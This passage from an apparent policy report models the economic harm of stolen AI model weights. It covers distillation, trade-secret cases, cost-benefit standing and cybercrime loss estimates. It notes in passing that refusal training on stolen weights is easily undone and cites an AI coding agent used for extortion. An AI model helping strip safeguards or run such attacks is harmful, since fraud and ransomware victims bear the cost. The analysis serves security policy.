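The model's age at the time of the theft also matters. Suppose a developer releases a better model every four months and a theft is equally likely at any time. The newest released model will then be two months old on average, which leaves five months of a seven-month gap. The earlier invented example assumed that a model was worth stealing for two years. That now looks too long for any single model, but a developer that keeps training new ones always has something worth stealing, so a yearly benefit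 is easier to work with.

Falling training costs shorten a stolen model's useful life because more people can build an equivalent. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a model that costs £400 million to train today would cost £200 million in eight months and £100 million in 16, before any saving from cheaper chips.

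### Distillation and the cost of running a model

A rival can also get much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Distillation is a legitimate technique, but Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* explains that developers can misuse it to acquire a competitor's capabilities faster and at lower cost.

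On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly warned about distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also found that distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the usual research costs, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

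The more a rival can learn through distillation, the less it gains by stealing the weights. But the agencies date the distillation campaigns to at least late 2024, so the gaps measured in 2026 already include their effect. An analyst who starts with the seven-month gap and subtracts time for distillation counts its effect twice. If American developers blocked distillation, the gap would probably widen, and protecting the weights would then avert more harm.

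Distillation may also fail to pass on the most dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 failed the hardest levels of a test of software exploit development, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If so, a government that has already distilled a model could still gain from stealing its weights.

The cost of running a stolen model also reduces the value of the theft. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers a future in which the computing power used to train frontier models stays near the level of GPT-4, while the power used to run them grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and running it at the scale on which customers use leading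 models would cost much more than training it.

Training runs have since grown beyond that level. Epoch AI's data put xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 24 times the training computation of GPT-4, although Epoch labels the figure speculative. Ord's point about running costs still holds, but how much it matters depends on who has the copy. A government that wants to run a stolen model across its economy needs many chips, so a shortage would limit the harm. A criminal group may need only a few runs. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at list prices. A thief renting hardware might pay several times that and still find extortion profitable.

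Ord also considers developers who use the extra computing power during training, for instance by having a model reason at length and then training a new model on the results. The weights then contain much of what the developer paid for, so a thief gets it without paying.

### Missing safeguards, unreleased models and further training

A stolen copy comes without the developer's filters, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

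Criminals can already download open-weight models and strip out their safeguards, so a stolen model helps them only to the extent that it is more capable. The theft adds less if they can get round the filters on a closed model, because they then already have some access to frontier capabilities. Better filters on a developer's own service therefore make its weights more valuable to a criminal.

A stolen model can stay useful considerably longer if it is taken before release. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones count from the closed model's release, but a thief inside a developer's network may find a model that is still months from release. If the developer holds a model back for three months after training and open-weight models catch up seven months after release, a thief who takes it on the day training ends has ten months of use. During the first three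 months, outsiders cannot produce a substitute by distilling the model because they cannot query it.

A thief can also train the copy further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the holder of a frontier model's weights can adapt it without further investment in research and development. The holder can also use it to generate training data for a new model, with no developer watching for suspicious accounts. If this lets the thief finish its next model several months sooner, some of the theft's effect continues after the original copy is obsolete. An analyst should add that effect separately, and only for thieves with the chips and staff to train a frontier model.

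### When the insights leak anyway

Developers also have to protect what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights give the thief a capability to use immediately, while stolen insights give the thief the ability to build further models. Insights are harder to guard because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, and some of the most valuable are simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

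If a government will get the insights anyway, protecting the weights averts less harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival state needs 12 months to match a frontier model on its own, but only six with the developer's insights. Keeping the weights from that state delays it by 12 months if the insights are secure, but by only six if they have leaked. If the rate of harm is constant, the leak halves the benefit of protecting the weights.

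Protecting the weights still matters. In the same example, securing the insights gains no time on the current model if the weights leak, because the state already has the model. RAND also notes that weights can reveal some of the insights behind them, and treats suitable protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting the insights. Protecting both is worth more than the sum of protecting each alone, so an analyst who values a weight-security programme has to state what the valuation assumes about the insights.

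RAND does not estimate how much harm the theft of individual insights would do, so the six months in the example would have to come from expert judgement. The adjustment also applies mainly to states and large companies. A criminal group without the computing power, data and engineers to carry out a training recipe could do little with it except sell it to someone who has them. Leaked insights therefore do much less to reduce the benefit of keeping a ready-made model away from criminals.

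## Deciding whose losses count

A theft of model weights can cost the developer money, weaken its country and expose people anywhere in the world to misuse. Others may gain from it. An analyst has to decide whose gains and losses to include, a question economists call standing. The answer can make $H$, the expected harm from one theft, several times larger or smaller. It also matters whether the analyst counts an averted loss as a saving or as part of the benefit.

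### What the developer loses

The developer's training cost is the easiest figure to find, but it is closer to what the thief saves than to what the developer loses. The developer still has the model after a theft and can keep selling access to it.

Lost sales are a better measure, provided the analyst counts lost profit and not lost revenue, since a developer with fewer customers also needs less computing power. The analyst should also exclude customers who would have left anyway. If the developer's shares are publicly traded, the analyst can instead measure how far its market value falls when news of the theft breaks. If a developer worth $500 billion saw its shares fall by 1%, the loss would be $5 billion. That fall already includes investors' guesses about future profits, so adding lost sales to it would count the same money twice. It may also reflect fear of lawsuits or new regulation,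 and an undiscovered theft would not move the share price.

American courts also have to decide whose losses and gains count when they value a stolen trade secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can recover its actual loss plus any gain to the thief not already counted in that loss, or it can instead recover a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost. In *Syntel v TriZetto*, a dispute over health-insurance software, TriZetto lost about $8.5 million in profits, while Syntel avoided about $285 million in development costs. A jury awarded TriZetto the larger sum under the Act. A federal appeals court overturned that award in 2023, partly because TriZetto's secret was still valuable and an injunction had stopped Syntel from using it. Other courts have let owners recover avoided development costs.

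In criminal cases, the federal sentencing guidelines use the actual loss or the loss the defendant intended, whichever is greater. Judges can estimate the loss from what a stolen trade secret cost to develop or from how much value the secret lost.

Estimates of what stolen information is worth can be very far apart, as they were in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors said Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. Prosecutors argued that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" and undercut a decade of Google's work (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing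 AI Tech for Chinese Firm*). The defence replied that the information had little economic value on its own and that the value came from Google's investment of billions (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*).

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The defence then asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding intended one. It cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents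 to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reported $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, and its spokesperson said that thefts of sensitive technology cost American industries billions of dollars a year (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

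Restitution repays losses that a victim can prove, so the $190,000 is not an estimate of what Google's technology was worth. Loss figures in other cases have also been modest. In Liming Li's case, the two sides agreed on a loss of about $206,582 for sentencing, according to the defence's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2025). Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive who took a confidential file from Google, accepted a loss estimate of up to $1.5 million, the Department of Justice reported.

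An analyst cannot use a court's figure for the owner's loss to measure the harm to the public. Chenguang Gong stole technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. The court ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice. If an enemy had used the technology to hide a missile launch, the damage would have been far greater, and almost none of it would have fallen on Gong's former employer.

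### When one company's loss is another's gain

Part of the developer's loss is a transfer, meaning someone else receives the money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign rival uses a stolen copy to sell a cheaper service and the developer loses $500 million in profit. The rival gains $300 million of it. Customers save $150 million through lower prices, $50 million of it in the developer's own country. The remaining $50 million is spent on moving customers between the services and running duplicate systems.

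| | Developer | Its country | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profit | −$500 million | −$500 million | −$500 million |
| Rival's extra profit | Not counted | Not counted | +$300 million |
| Customers' savings | Not counted | +$50 million | +$150 million |
| Total | −$500 million | −$450 million | −$50 million |

The developer's country loses nearly as much as the developer does, because most of the money the developer loses goes to a rival abroad. The world loses only the $50 million that nobody receives. If the rival were in the developer's country, that country's loss would shrink too.

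Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967) that theft wastes resources even though it transfers wealth, because thieves spend effort on stealing and owners spend money on locks. Developers who expect theft may also invest less in new models. That could be a large loss to the world if those models would have been useful, but the developer's lost profit is a poor guide to its size, so an analyst should estimate it directly.

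### Subtracting the private loss from the cost

Because HSE takes a developer's own savings off the cost of a measure, the test needs one more term. If $S$ is the expected saving and $B$ covers only harm to other people, the developer may refuse only if

$$\frac{C - S}{B} > D,$$

so the most it can have to spend is $S + DB$.

The rule makes sense because a company already has a reason to spend a dollar to save itself a dollar, but has much less reason to prevent losses to strangers. Those losses are externalities, meaning they fall on people who do not decide how much to spend on preventing them. The disproportion factor gives these external losses extra weight.

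Take the control that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%, and suppose that a theft would cost the developer $500 million and other people $200 million. The control then saves the developer an expected $20 million a year and averts $8 million of harm to others. With a factor of 10, an analyst could reach three different limits, depending on what happens to the private loss:

| Treatment of the $500 million | Most the developer must spend per year | Control costing $90 million | Control costing $150 million |
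|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $80 million | May refuse | May refuse |
| Subtracted from cost, as HSE asks | $100 million | Required | May refuse |
| Added to the benefit | $280 million | Required | Required |

Adding the private loss to the benefit raises the limit by $180 million a year, which is nine times the expected saving. A regulator who did this would force the developer to buy a $150 million control that the test does not require. Leaving the loss out is also a mistake, because it would let the developer refuse a $90 million control. After subtracting the savings, that control costs only $70 million, which is less than nine times the benefit to others.

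HSE lists avoided damage and reinstatement costs among the savings, so the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding systems clearly belongs there. Profit lost when customers leave is less clear, because HSE makes counting market share optional. A developer could leave that profit out and make the control look more expensive. If the whole $500 million were lost profit, leaving it out would lower the limit from $100 million to $80 million. An analyst assessing a control that costs between those two amounts should say that the verdict depends on this choice.

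HSE makes an exception for safety-related equipment, such as a plant that treats hazardous waste. The cost of reinstating such equipment may count as a benefit, so the factor applies to that cost. By analogy, if a theft forced a developer to rebuild a system that screens requests for dangerous biology, the rebuilding cost might qualify. The model itself normally would not qualify, because the developer still has it and most of its uses are unrelated to safety.

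The two sides of the calculation also have different discount rates. HSE wants future savings discounted at 3.5% a year or more, and safety benefits at no more than 1.5%. This makes little difference over the few months or years that matter for one model.

### Harm at home and harm abroad

American officials have argued for years over whether to count harm to foreigners when they set the social cost of carbon. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* describes this kind of figure as a monetary estimate of the economic impacts of emitting one additional ton of a greenhouse gas. Carbon is a useful precedent because a country that limits its emissions pays for the cuts itself, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

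Whether an estimate counts losses worldwide or only in one country makes a large difference to the value it gives. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office compared federal estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted that year. At a discount rate of 3%, the estimate was about $50 when it counted damage worldwide and about $7 when it counted only damage to the United States.

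Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guide to regulatory analysis, contains the general US rule on standing, meaning whose benefits and costs count. The 2003 version directs agencies to focus on US citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). From 2009, the Obama administration nevertheless counted worldwide damage from carbon emissions because their impact is global (ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric to Side Burner*). The first Trump administration went back to counting domestic damage.

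OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) kept US citizens and residents as the main focus "in many circumstances", but it gave agencies more freedom to include people abroad. One accepted reason was that counting global effects might encourage other countries to do the same. OMB rescinded this version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

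The second Trump administration went further on carbon. In May 2025, new guidance revoked a Biden-era figure of $190 a ton (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). That figure included damage worldwide, but it was also higher because it used a lower discount rate and newer estimates of the damage, so comparing it with the $7 would exaggerate the effect of counting losses abroad. In the guidance, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more, and expected that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions.

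Clark's main reason was uncertainty about things such as future economic growth, population and technology. Clark argued that highly uncertain dollar figures mislead people when agencies weigh them against more concrete costs. A developer could say much the same about the harm from weight theft. But an agency that leaves a harm out of its calculation in effect values it at zero, which is also a guess.

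Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi made the best-known case for domestic standing in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits in U.S. Regulatory Analyses* (2016). They argued that American regulatory analysis has traditionally served the people the government represents, who also bear the costs of its rules. On this view, an agency that counts benefits to foreigners when it regulates carbon should explain why it does not count them for other rules. If every agency counted them, much American public money would go to helping people in poorer countries, where it buys more. Americans may well care about foreigners, but Gayer and Viscusi's position is that an analyst should ask how much Americans would pay to help them, instead of assuming that Americans value a foreigner's loss as highly as their own.

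Matthew Kotchen's *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2018) offers a reason for a self-interested country to go beyond domestic damage. Kotchen considers what carbon price a country would want all countries, itself included, to use. In a simple version, suppose that each extra ton cut anywhere saves the country $d$, and that the country makes a share $a$ of the extra cuts. If the common price is $s$, each extra ton cut worldwide costs the country $as$. The country wants the price to rise until that cost equals the saving, so its preferred price is

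$$s = \frac{d}{a}.$$

With domestic damage of $7 a ton and a 20% share of the cuts, the country would prefer a price of $35. With a 14% share it would prefer $50, the full global figure. Both prices are well above $7 because the country also gains when others cut their emissions. The argument depends on other countries adopting the price too, since a country that adopts it alone pays for cuts that mostly benefit foreigners and may get nothing in return.

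### Applying the precedent to a stolen model

A criminal with a stolen American model can defraud people in Brazil or shut down a hospital in France. Suppose that $40 million of the $200 million in harm to others falls on people in the developer's own country. If only those people count, the control averts $1.6 million of harm a year instead of $8 million, and the most the developer must spend falls from $100 million to $36 million. The developer may then refuse the $90 million control that the test required when everyone counted.

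Kotchen's argument is weaker here than for carbon because many countries emit carbon dioxide but only a few have frontier developers. Suppose one country would pay 80% of the cost of better security worldwide and suffer 20% of the harm from misuse. By the same formula, it would want all developers to count only 25% of the global harm, barely more than its own 20%. A country with 4% of the victims and 1% of the costs would want them to count four times the global harm. The countries with the most developers therefore have little self-interested reason to count foreign victims fully, and they are also the best placed to require better security.

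Gayer and Viscusi's argument is also somewhat weaker here. A frontier developer sells to customers in many countries and can pass some of its security costs on to them, so foreigners may help pay for the control. Some of the harm abroad will also affect the home country. If an attack closes a foreign supplier, domestic firms may run out of parts, and a disease released in one country can spread to another. An analyst who counts only citizens and residents should still include those effects.

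Their argument is also about what a government owes the people it represents, whereas the gross disproportion test is about what an organisation owes the people it puts at risk. HSE did not ask the nationality of the 20 people who might die at its chemical plant. Its checklist includes risks to workers, "members of the public" and "the wider community", and a foreign visitor would count like anyone else. British legislation does not normally reach harm in other countries, so a court might well hold that a victim in Brazil falls outside the duty. But the developer's responsibility for the risk does not depend on where the victim lives, which is a good reason to use worldwide harm as the main figure.

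The analyst should still report the domestic figure beside it, because a US agency following the 2003 circular would have to start with the domestic figure. If the domestic harm a control averts is enough to justify it, the argument about standing doesn't change the verdict.

### Whether a rival's gains count

A foreign government or company that steals a model gains something valuable, and if everyone in the world has standing, the analyst might seem bound to count that gain as a benefit. Counting it gives a strange result in the invented example, where the rival and the customers gain $450 million from the theft and victims of misuse lose $200 million. People outside the developer are $250 million better off on net, so the benefit of preventing the theft is negative and the gross disproportion test would not require any control.

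In *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1986), Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae asked whose gains and losses should count, including whether criminals' gains should. Richard Zerbe later argued that analysts should use legal rights to decide. A thief has no right to stolen goods, so analysts need not count the thief's loss of them. Someone who rejects the relevant law can also reject this answer. A rival government, for example, might claim that export controls had unfairly denied it the technology. But that objection concerns export controls and does not give the government a claim on a private company's model.

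HSE's rules lead to the same answer more simply. HSE counts a control's costs only if they fall on the duty-holder, in this case the developer. It therefore excludes the profit a thief loses when the control prevents a theft, and the savings customers lose because prices don't fall.

Some people who benefit from a theft have done nothing wrong. If a stolen model helps a hospital in the rival country find a treatment sooner, its patients gain. An analyst studying the welfare of the whole world should record that gain separately. The analyst must also record the harm if the rival government uses the copy to track down dissidents. Counting foreigners can therefore raise or lower the estimated harm from a theft by a rival state.

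Most of what a rival gains from stolen weights is not an equal loss to the developer's country. If the rival saves $400 million by not training its own model, the developer's country does not become $400 million poorer. The country loses if the rival uses the model to break into its networks or take its export markets, or spends the saved money on a more dangerous successor. A gain in military power is sometimes close to an equal loss, since it can endanger the other side.

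The safest treatment is to give the rival's gain itself no value and count what the rival does with it. Break-ins go under misuse, and a shorter lead goes under the race between states. An analyst who adds a separate entry for the rival's increased power will count some of the same harm twice. The rival's gain is not a usable measure of harm, even though governments often make decisions about military power without a cost-benefit analysis.

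### Deaths in poorer countries

Giving foreign victims standing does not settle what value to put on their deaths. People with less money can pay less to reduce a risk, so studies find a lower value of a statistical life in poorer countries. Economists often adjust for this with the formula

$$V_2 = V_1 \left(\frac{Y_2}{Y_1}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values in two countries, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are their average incomes, and the elasticity $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the value responds to income. With an elasticity of 1, the value falls in proportion to income. If the American value is $14.2 million, the value in a country with one-twentieth of the income is $710,000. With an elasticity of 1.5 it is only about $159,000.

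Suppose an attack with a stolen model kills 10 people in the United States and 90 in the poorer country. If every death is valued at the American figure, the total loss is $1.42 billion. With an elasticity of 1, the total is about $206 million, and more than two-thirds of that comes from the 10 American deaths.

In the mid-1990s, governments of developing countries objected when an economics chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on studies that valued deaths in poor countries at a fraction of those in rich ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency still scaled the value of deaths in each country by income when it produced the $190 carbon price, so that estimate includes harm to people worldwide but assigns a lower value to deaths in poorer countries.

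The argument for using a lower value in poor countries is that it respects the choices of the people at risk. If a poor country taxed its citizens at the American rate for safety, it would take money that they would rather spend on food or schools. This is a good argument when the people at risk pay for their own protection, but in a weight-security case the developer pays. If the developer rejects a security control because the likely victims are poor, those victims do not receive the money it saves.

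Economists who want to keep the income adjustment can still account for a dollar mattering more to a poor person. They commonly multiply each person's losses by a weight that rises as income falls. If a dollar is worth 20 times as much to someone with one-twentieth of the income, the weight is 20, and the $710,000 becomes $14.2 million again. With an elasticity of 1, this weighting exactly cancels the income adjustment. Other weights would give a different answer. To be consistent, an analyst would also have to weight financial losses and the cost of the control.

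HSE uses the same average value for everyone in Britain, so a death in a poor town counts as much as one in a rich town, even though people in the poor town could not pay as much to prevent it. An analyst who includes foreign victims in the British test should use that average for them too, then check whether income-adjusted values would change the result.

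## Pricing misuse of stolen weights

A thief could use a stolen model to break into computers, defraud people or help make a biological weapon. Computer crime is the easiest of these to price, because it happens every day and researchers can survey victims about their losses. The same formula applies to biological attacks, but they are so rare that analysts have almost no loss data to put into it, so it produces a usable figure only for computer crime.

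### Attempts, successes and losses

For each kind of attack, the expected-harm model multiplies the number of attempts in a year, $N$, by the share that succeed, $P$, and the loss from each success, $h$. The analyst does this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it, then subtracts. Adding up the differences over all kinds of attack, $j$, gives the harm that AI adds:

$$\Delta E = \sum_j \left(N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0}\right).$$

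Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals try to extort 1,000 companies a year, succeed with 10% of them and cost each victim $1 million. The yearly loss is $100 million. If AI lets them make 1,500 attempts and succeed with 12%, the loss rises to $180 million, so AI has added $80 million. Because the loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the loss per victim, moderate increases in the first two nearly doubled it.

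*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, with ransom demands of up to $500,000. AI evidently raised the number of attempts, and probably the success rate too. The case still doesn't give us a price for the misuse, because the ransom demands don't show what victims paid, and nobody knows how many of the 17 the criminal would have attacked without AI.

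### What computer crime costs now

The estimate also needs a baseline for the yearly cost of computer crime before AI adds to it. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, puts this cost at about $500 billion worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 published estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Some of the highest came from security companies, which have a commercial reason to publish high figures. For their own estimate, the researchers scaled up an American survey of individuals to get about $200 billion in personal losses, and a British government survey of businesses to get another $200 billion in stolen money and clean-up costs. The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence.

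An alternative estimate starts from losses in crimes reported to the FBI, which came to $16.6 billion in 2024. Assuming losses in other countries are proportional to national income, the world total is about $630 billion if victims report a tenth of their losses and about $70 billion if they report 90%. The surveys are a better starting point because this estimate varies ninefold with the assumed reporting rate.

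The baseline leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security. It includes money that moves from victims to criminals, which is right here because a thief's gains do not count. However, most of the baseline is financial loss, which HSE's version of the test leaves out. An analyst who follows HSE strictly could count patients who die when an attack shuts down a hospital, but not savings a pensioner loses to fraud. The figures below use the wider version of the test.

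Nobody will be able to check a valuation of weight theft against changes in this total. A 20% rise would add $100 billion a year, but Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete for anyone to directly detect a rise caused by AI.

### What a model like Mythos Preview might add

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to put AI's contribution in dollars. It aims to help developers agree on when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, so it prices a model's release rather than its theft. It divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimates how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add in a year if anyone could use it through a public interface while the developer kept the weights.

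| Kind of attack | Yearly loss without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small businesses | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | $100 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | $50 billion | $6.0 billion |
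| Four kinds of attack by the most skilled groups | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

For ransomware against large companies, the estimate assumes that criminals make 50,000 attempts a year without AI and that half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It assumes that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed, so the 3,000 extra successes cost another $12 billion. The last row of the table is small because the attempts AI adds against the hardest targets are assumed to come from less skilled attackers, nearly all of whom would fail.

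The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. Real companies may be harder to break into than a simulated network. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied together the chances of completing each stage of such an attack, taken mostly from an earlier study, and got 8.4%. They call the sevenfold gap an open question and use the 60%. With 8.4%, the two rows for large companies would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

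The table also counts only the extra attempts that AI makes possible. The general formula would count the existing attackers too, since they can use AI to succeed more often. If they reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues assume for the new attempts, the first six rows would add another $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion. Existing attackers may gain less than newcomers, but they probably gain something.

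Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence supports the individual rows. They chose the numbers of attempts, success rates and losses so that the rows would add up to $500 billion, and they describe the large share assigned to simple crimes as "a modelling choice". The percentages of extra attempts are their own judgements. They also treat the kinds of attack as separate, although a stolen password counted in the first row may lead to a ransomware attack counted in the fifth. They give single figures and do not calculate a range for the total.

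Another problem is that a fifth of the baseline is spending on defence rather than losses from successful attacks. Spreading this spending over the rows assumes that it will rise in step with crime. Excluding it would reduce the $67.9 billion to about $54 billion.

Anterola and colleagues firmly conclude only that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even with a $100 billion baseline, which gives $13.6 billion.

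### From the price of a release to the price of a leak

Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, $s$, to allow for different kinds of access. They set $s$ at 1 for a public interface and 2 for open weights, so publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion a year in harm.

If a thief's copy ends up on the internet, the model becomes open-weight, and the leak costs the difference between the harm afterwards and the harm that the model was already adding:

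$$\text{cost of leak} = (s_{\text{open}} - s_{\text{before}}) \times \$67.9 \text{ billion}.$$

| Who could use the model before the leak | Harm before | Harm after | Cost of the leak per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion | $135.8 billion | About $135.8 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.3 billion | $135.8 billion | $135.5 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger filters | $39.3 billion | $135.8 billion | $96.5 billion |
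| Anyone | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion | $67.9 billion |

On these figures, the leak of a model that only staff could use costs twice as much as the leak of a model that was already public.

The $67.9 billion in the last row follows directly from setting the factor for open weights at 2, and is not a finding about leaks. Doubling the harm adds an amount equal to the original harm. If open weights increased the harm by only a fifth, the leak of a public model would cost $13.6 billion a year, and if they tripled it, the leak would cost $135.8 billion. The figure for a staff-only model is less sensitive to the factor. Lowering the factor to 1.2 reduces that figure by 40%, to $81.5 billion, compared with an 80% reduction for the public model.

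Anterola and colleagues have reasons to think open weights are more dangerous, such as the ease of removing safeguards. None of these reasons implies a factor of 2, and the paper calls its exposure factors "uncited author priors". A developer could get some evidence by measuring how much attempted misuse its filters and account closures stop. If they stop half, losing them would double misuse, as long as criminals could afford to run the model themselves.

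### Subtracting what criminals already have

These figures compare the model with a world in which criminals have no useful AI, rather than with the models they can already download. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a weaker model that never completes the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year through a public interface, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other simple crimes. Only $18 billion of the $67.9 billion depends on the stronger model's ability to break into large companies.

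If criminals can already download a model of the weaker kind, they will commit most of the simple crimes whether or not a theft takes place, so the theft adds only the $18 billion part. With an exposure factor of 2, that is $36 billion a year if only staff could use the stolen model before the theft, and $18 billion if the model was already public. Both are about a quarter of the corresponding figures in the table.

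This calculation assumes that a stronger model is no better at fraud than a weaker one, which probably makes the result too low. The result would be too high if an open-weight model could sometimes complete the simulated attack, and open-weight models keep improving. An analyst valuing a theft in late 2026 should redo the subtraction with the newest models on both sides.

A yearly figure also has to be scaled to the useful life of the copy. At $36 billion a year, the loss over seven months is $21 billion if the copy becomes public at once. With the invented chances of publication used earlier, the expected loss per theft is between $2.8 billion and $4.6 billion, depending on how soon the thieves' copies spread. A control that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1% would then avert between $113 million and $185 million of harm a year, not counting harm from copies the thieves keep to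 themselves.

If attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time instead of 60%, the same control averts only $16 million to $26 million of harm a year. A developer and a regulator who disagreed only about this rate could reach opposite conclusions about a $500 million control. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend at most $260 million at the lower rate, compared with at least $1.1 billion at the higher one.

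### Allowing for better defence

AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws, filter out scam messages and notice intruders. The $67.9 billion total leaves this out. Anterola and colleagues recalculated it assuming that AI-assisted defence prevents part of the added harm from phishing, malware, email fraud and ransomware against small businesses. The total falls to $55.5 billion if defenders prevent 25% of that harm, $43.1 billion if they prevent 50% and $30.7 billion if they prevent 75%. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion, mostly from attacks on large companies.

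They limited the adjustment to simple crimes because they believe defensive AI is most mature there, which they say is a judgement rather than a measurement. For a leak, an adjustment for attacks on large companies would be more useful, because those attacks are most of what remains after we subtract the crimes that criminals could commit with existing models. If AI helped large companies repel half of these attacks, the cost of the leak would halve as well.

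An analyst should also be careful about treating a theft like a release. When a developer releases a model, defenders can use it as soon as attackers can, but few law-abiding companies would run a stolen copy. If a thief takes a model before release, attackers may have it for months while defenders use older ones, so little of the defensive benefit of a release would be there to offset the harm. If the developer knows about the theft, it could narrow the gap by giving defenders early access.

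### Building up from one ransomware scenario

Anterola and colleagues divide up a world total, while SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, builds its estimate up from particular attackers and victims. Its method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), has six steps. The analyst chooses scenarios, models each one, estimates the harm without AI, picks test scores that indicate how capable an AI model is, asks experts how each level of capability would change the numbers, and combines their answers.

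Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. One scenario has ten groups of skilled criminals who break into small businesses through flaws in their public websites, steal their data and encrypt their files. Without AI, each group makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $0.8 million. The expected loss is

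$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8 \text{ million} \approx \$102 \text{ million a year}.$$

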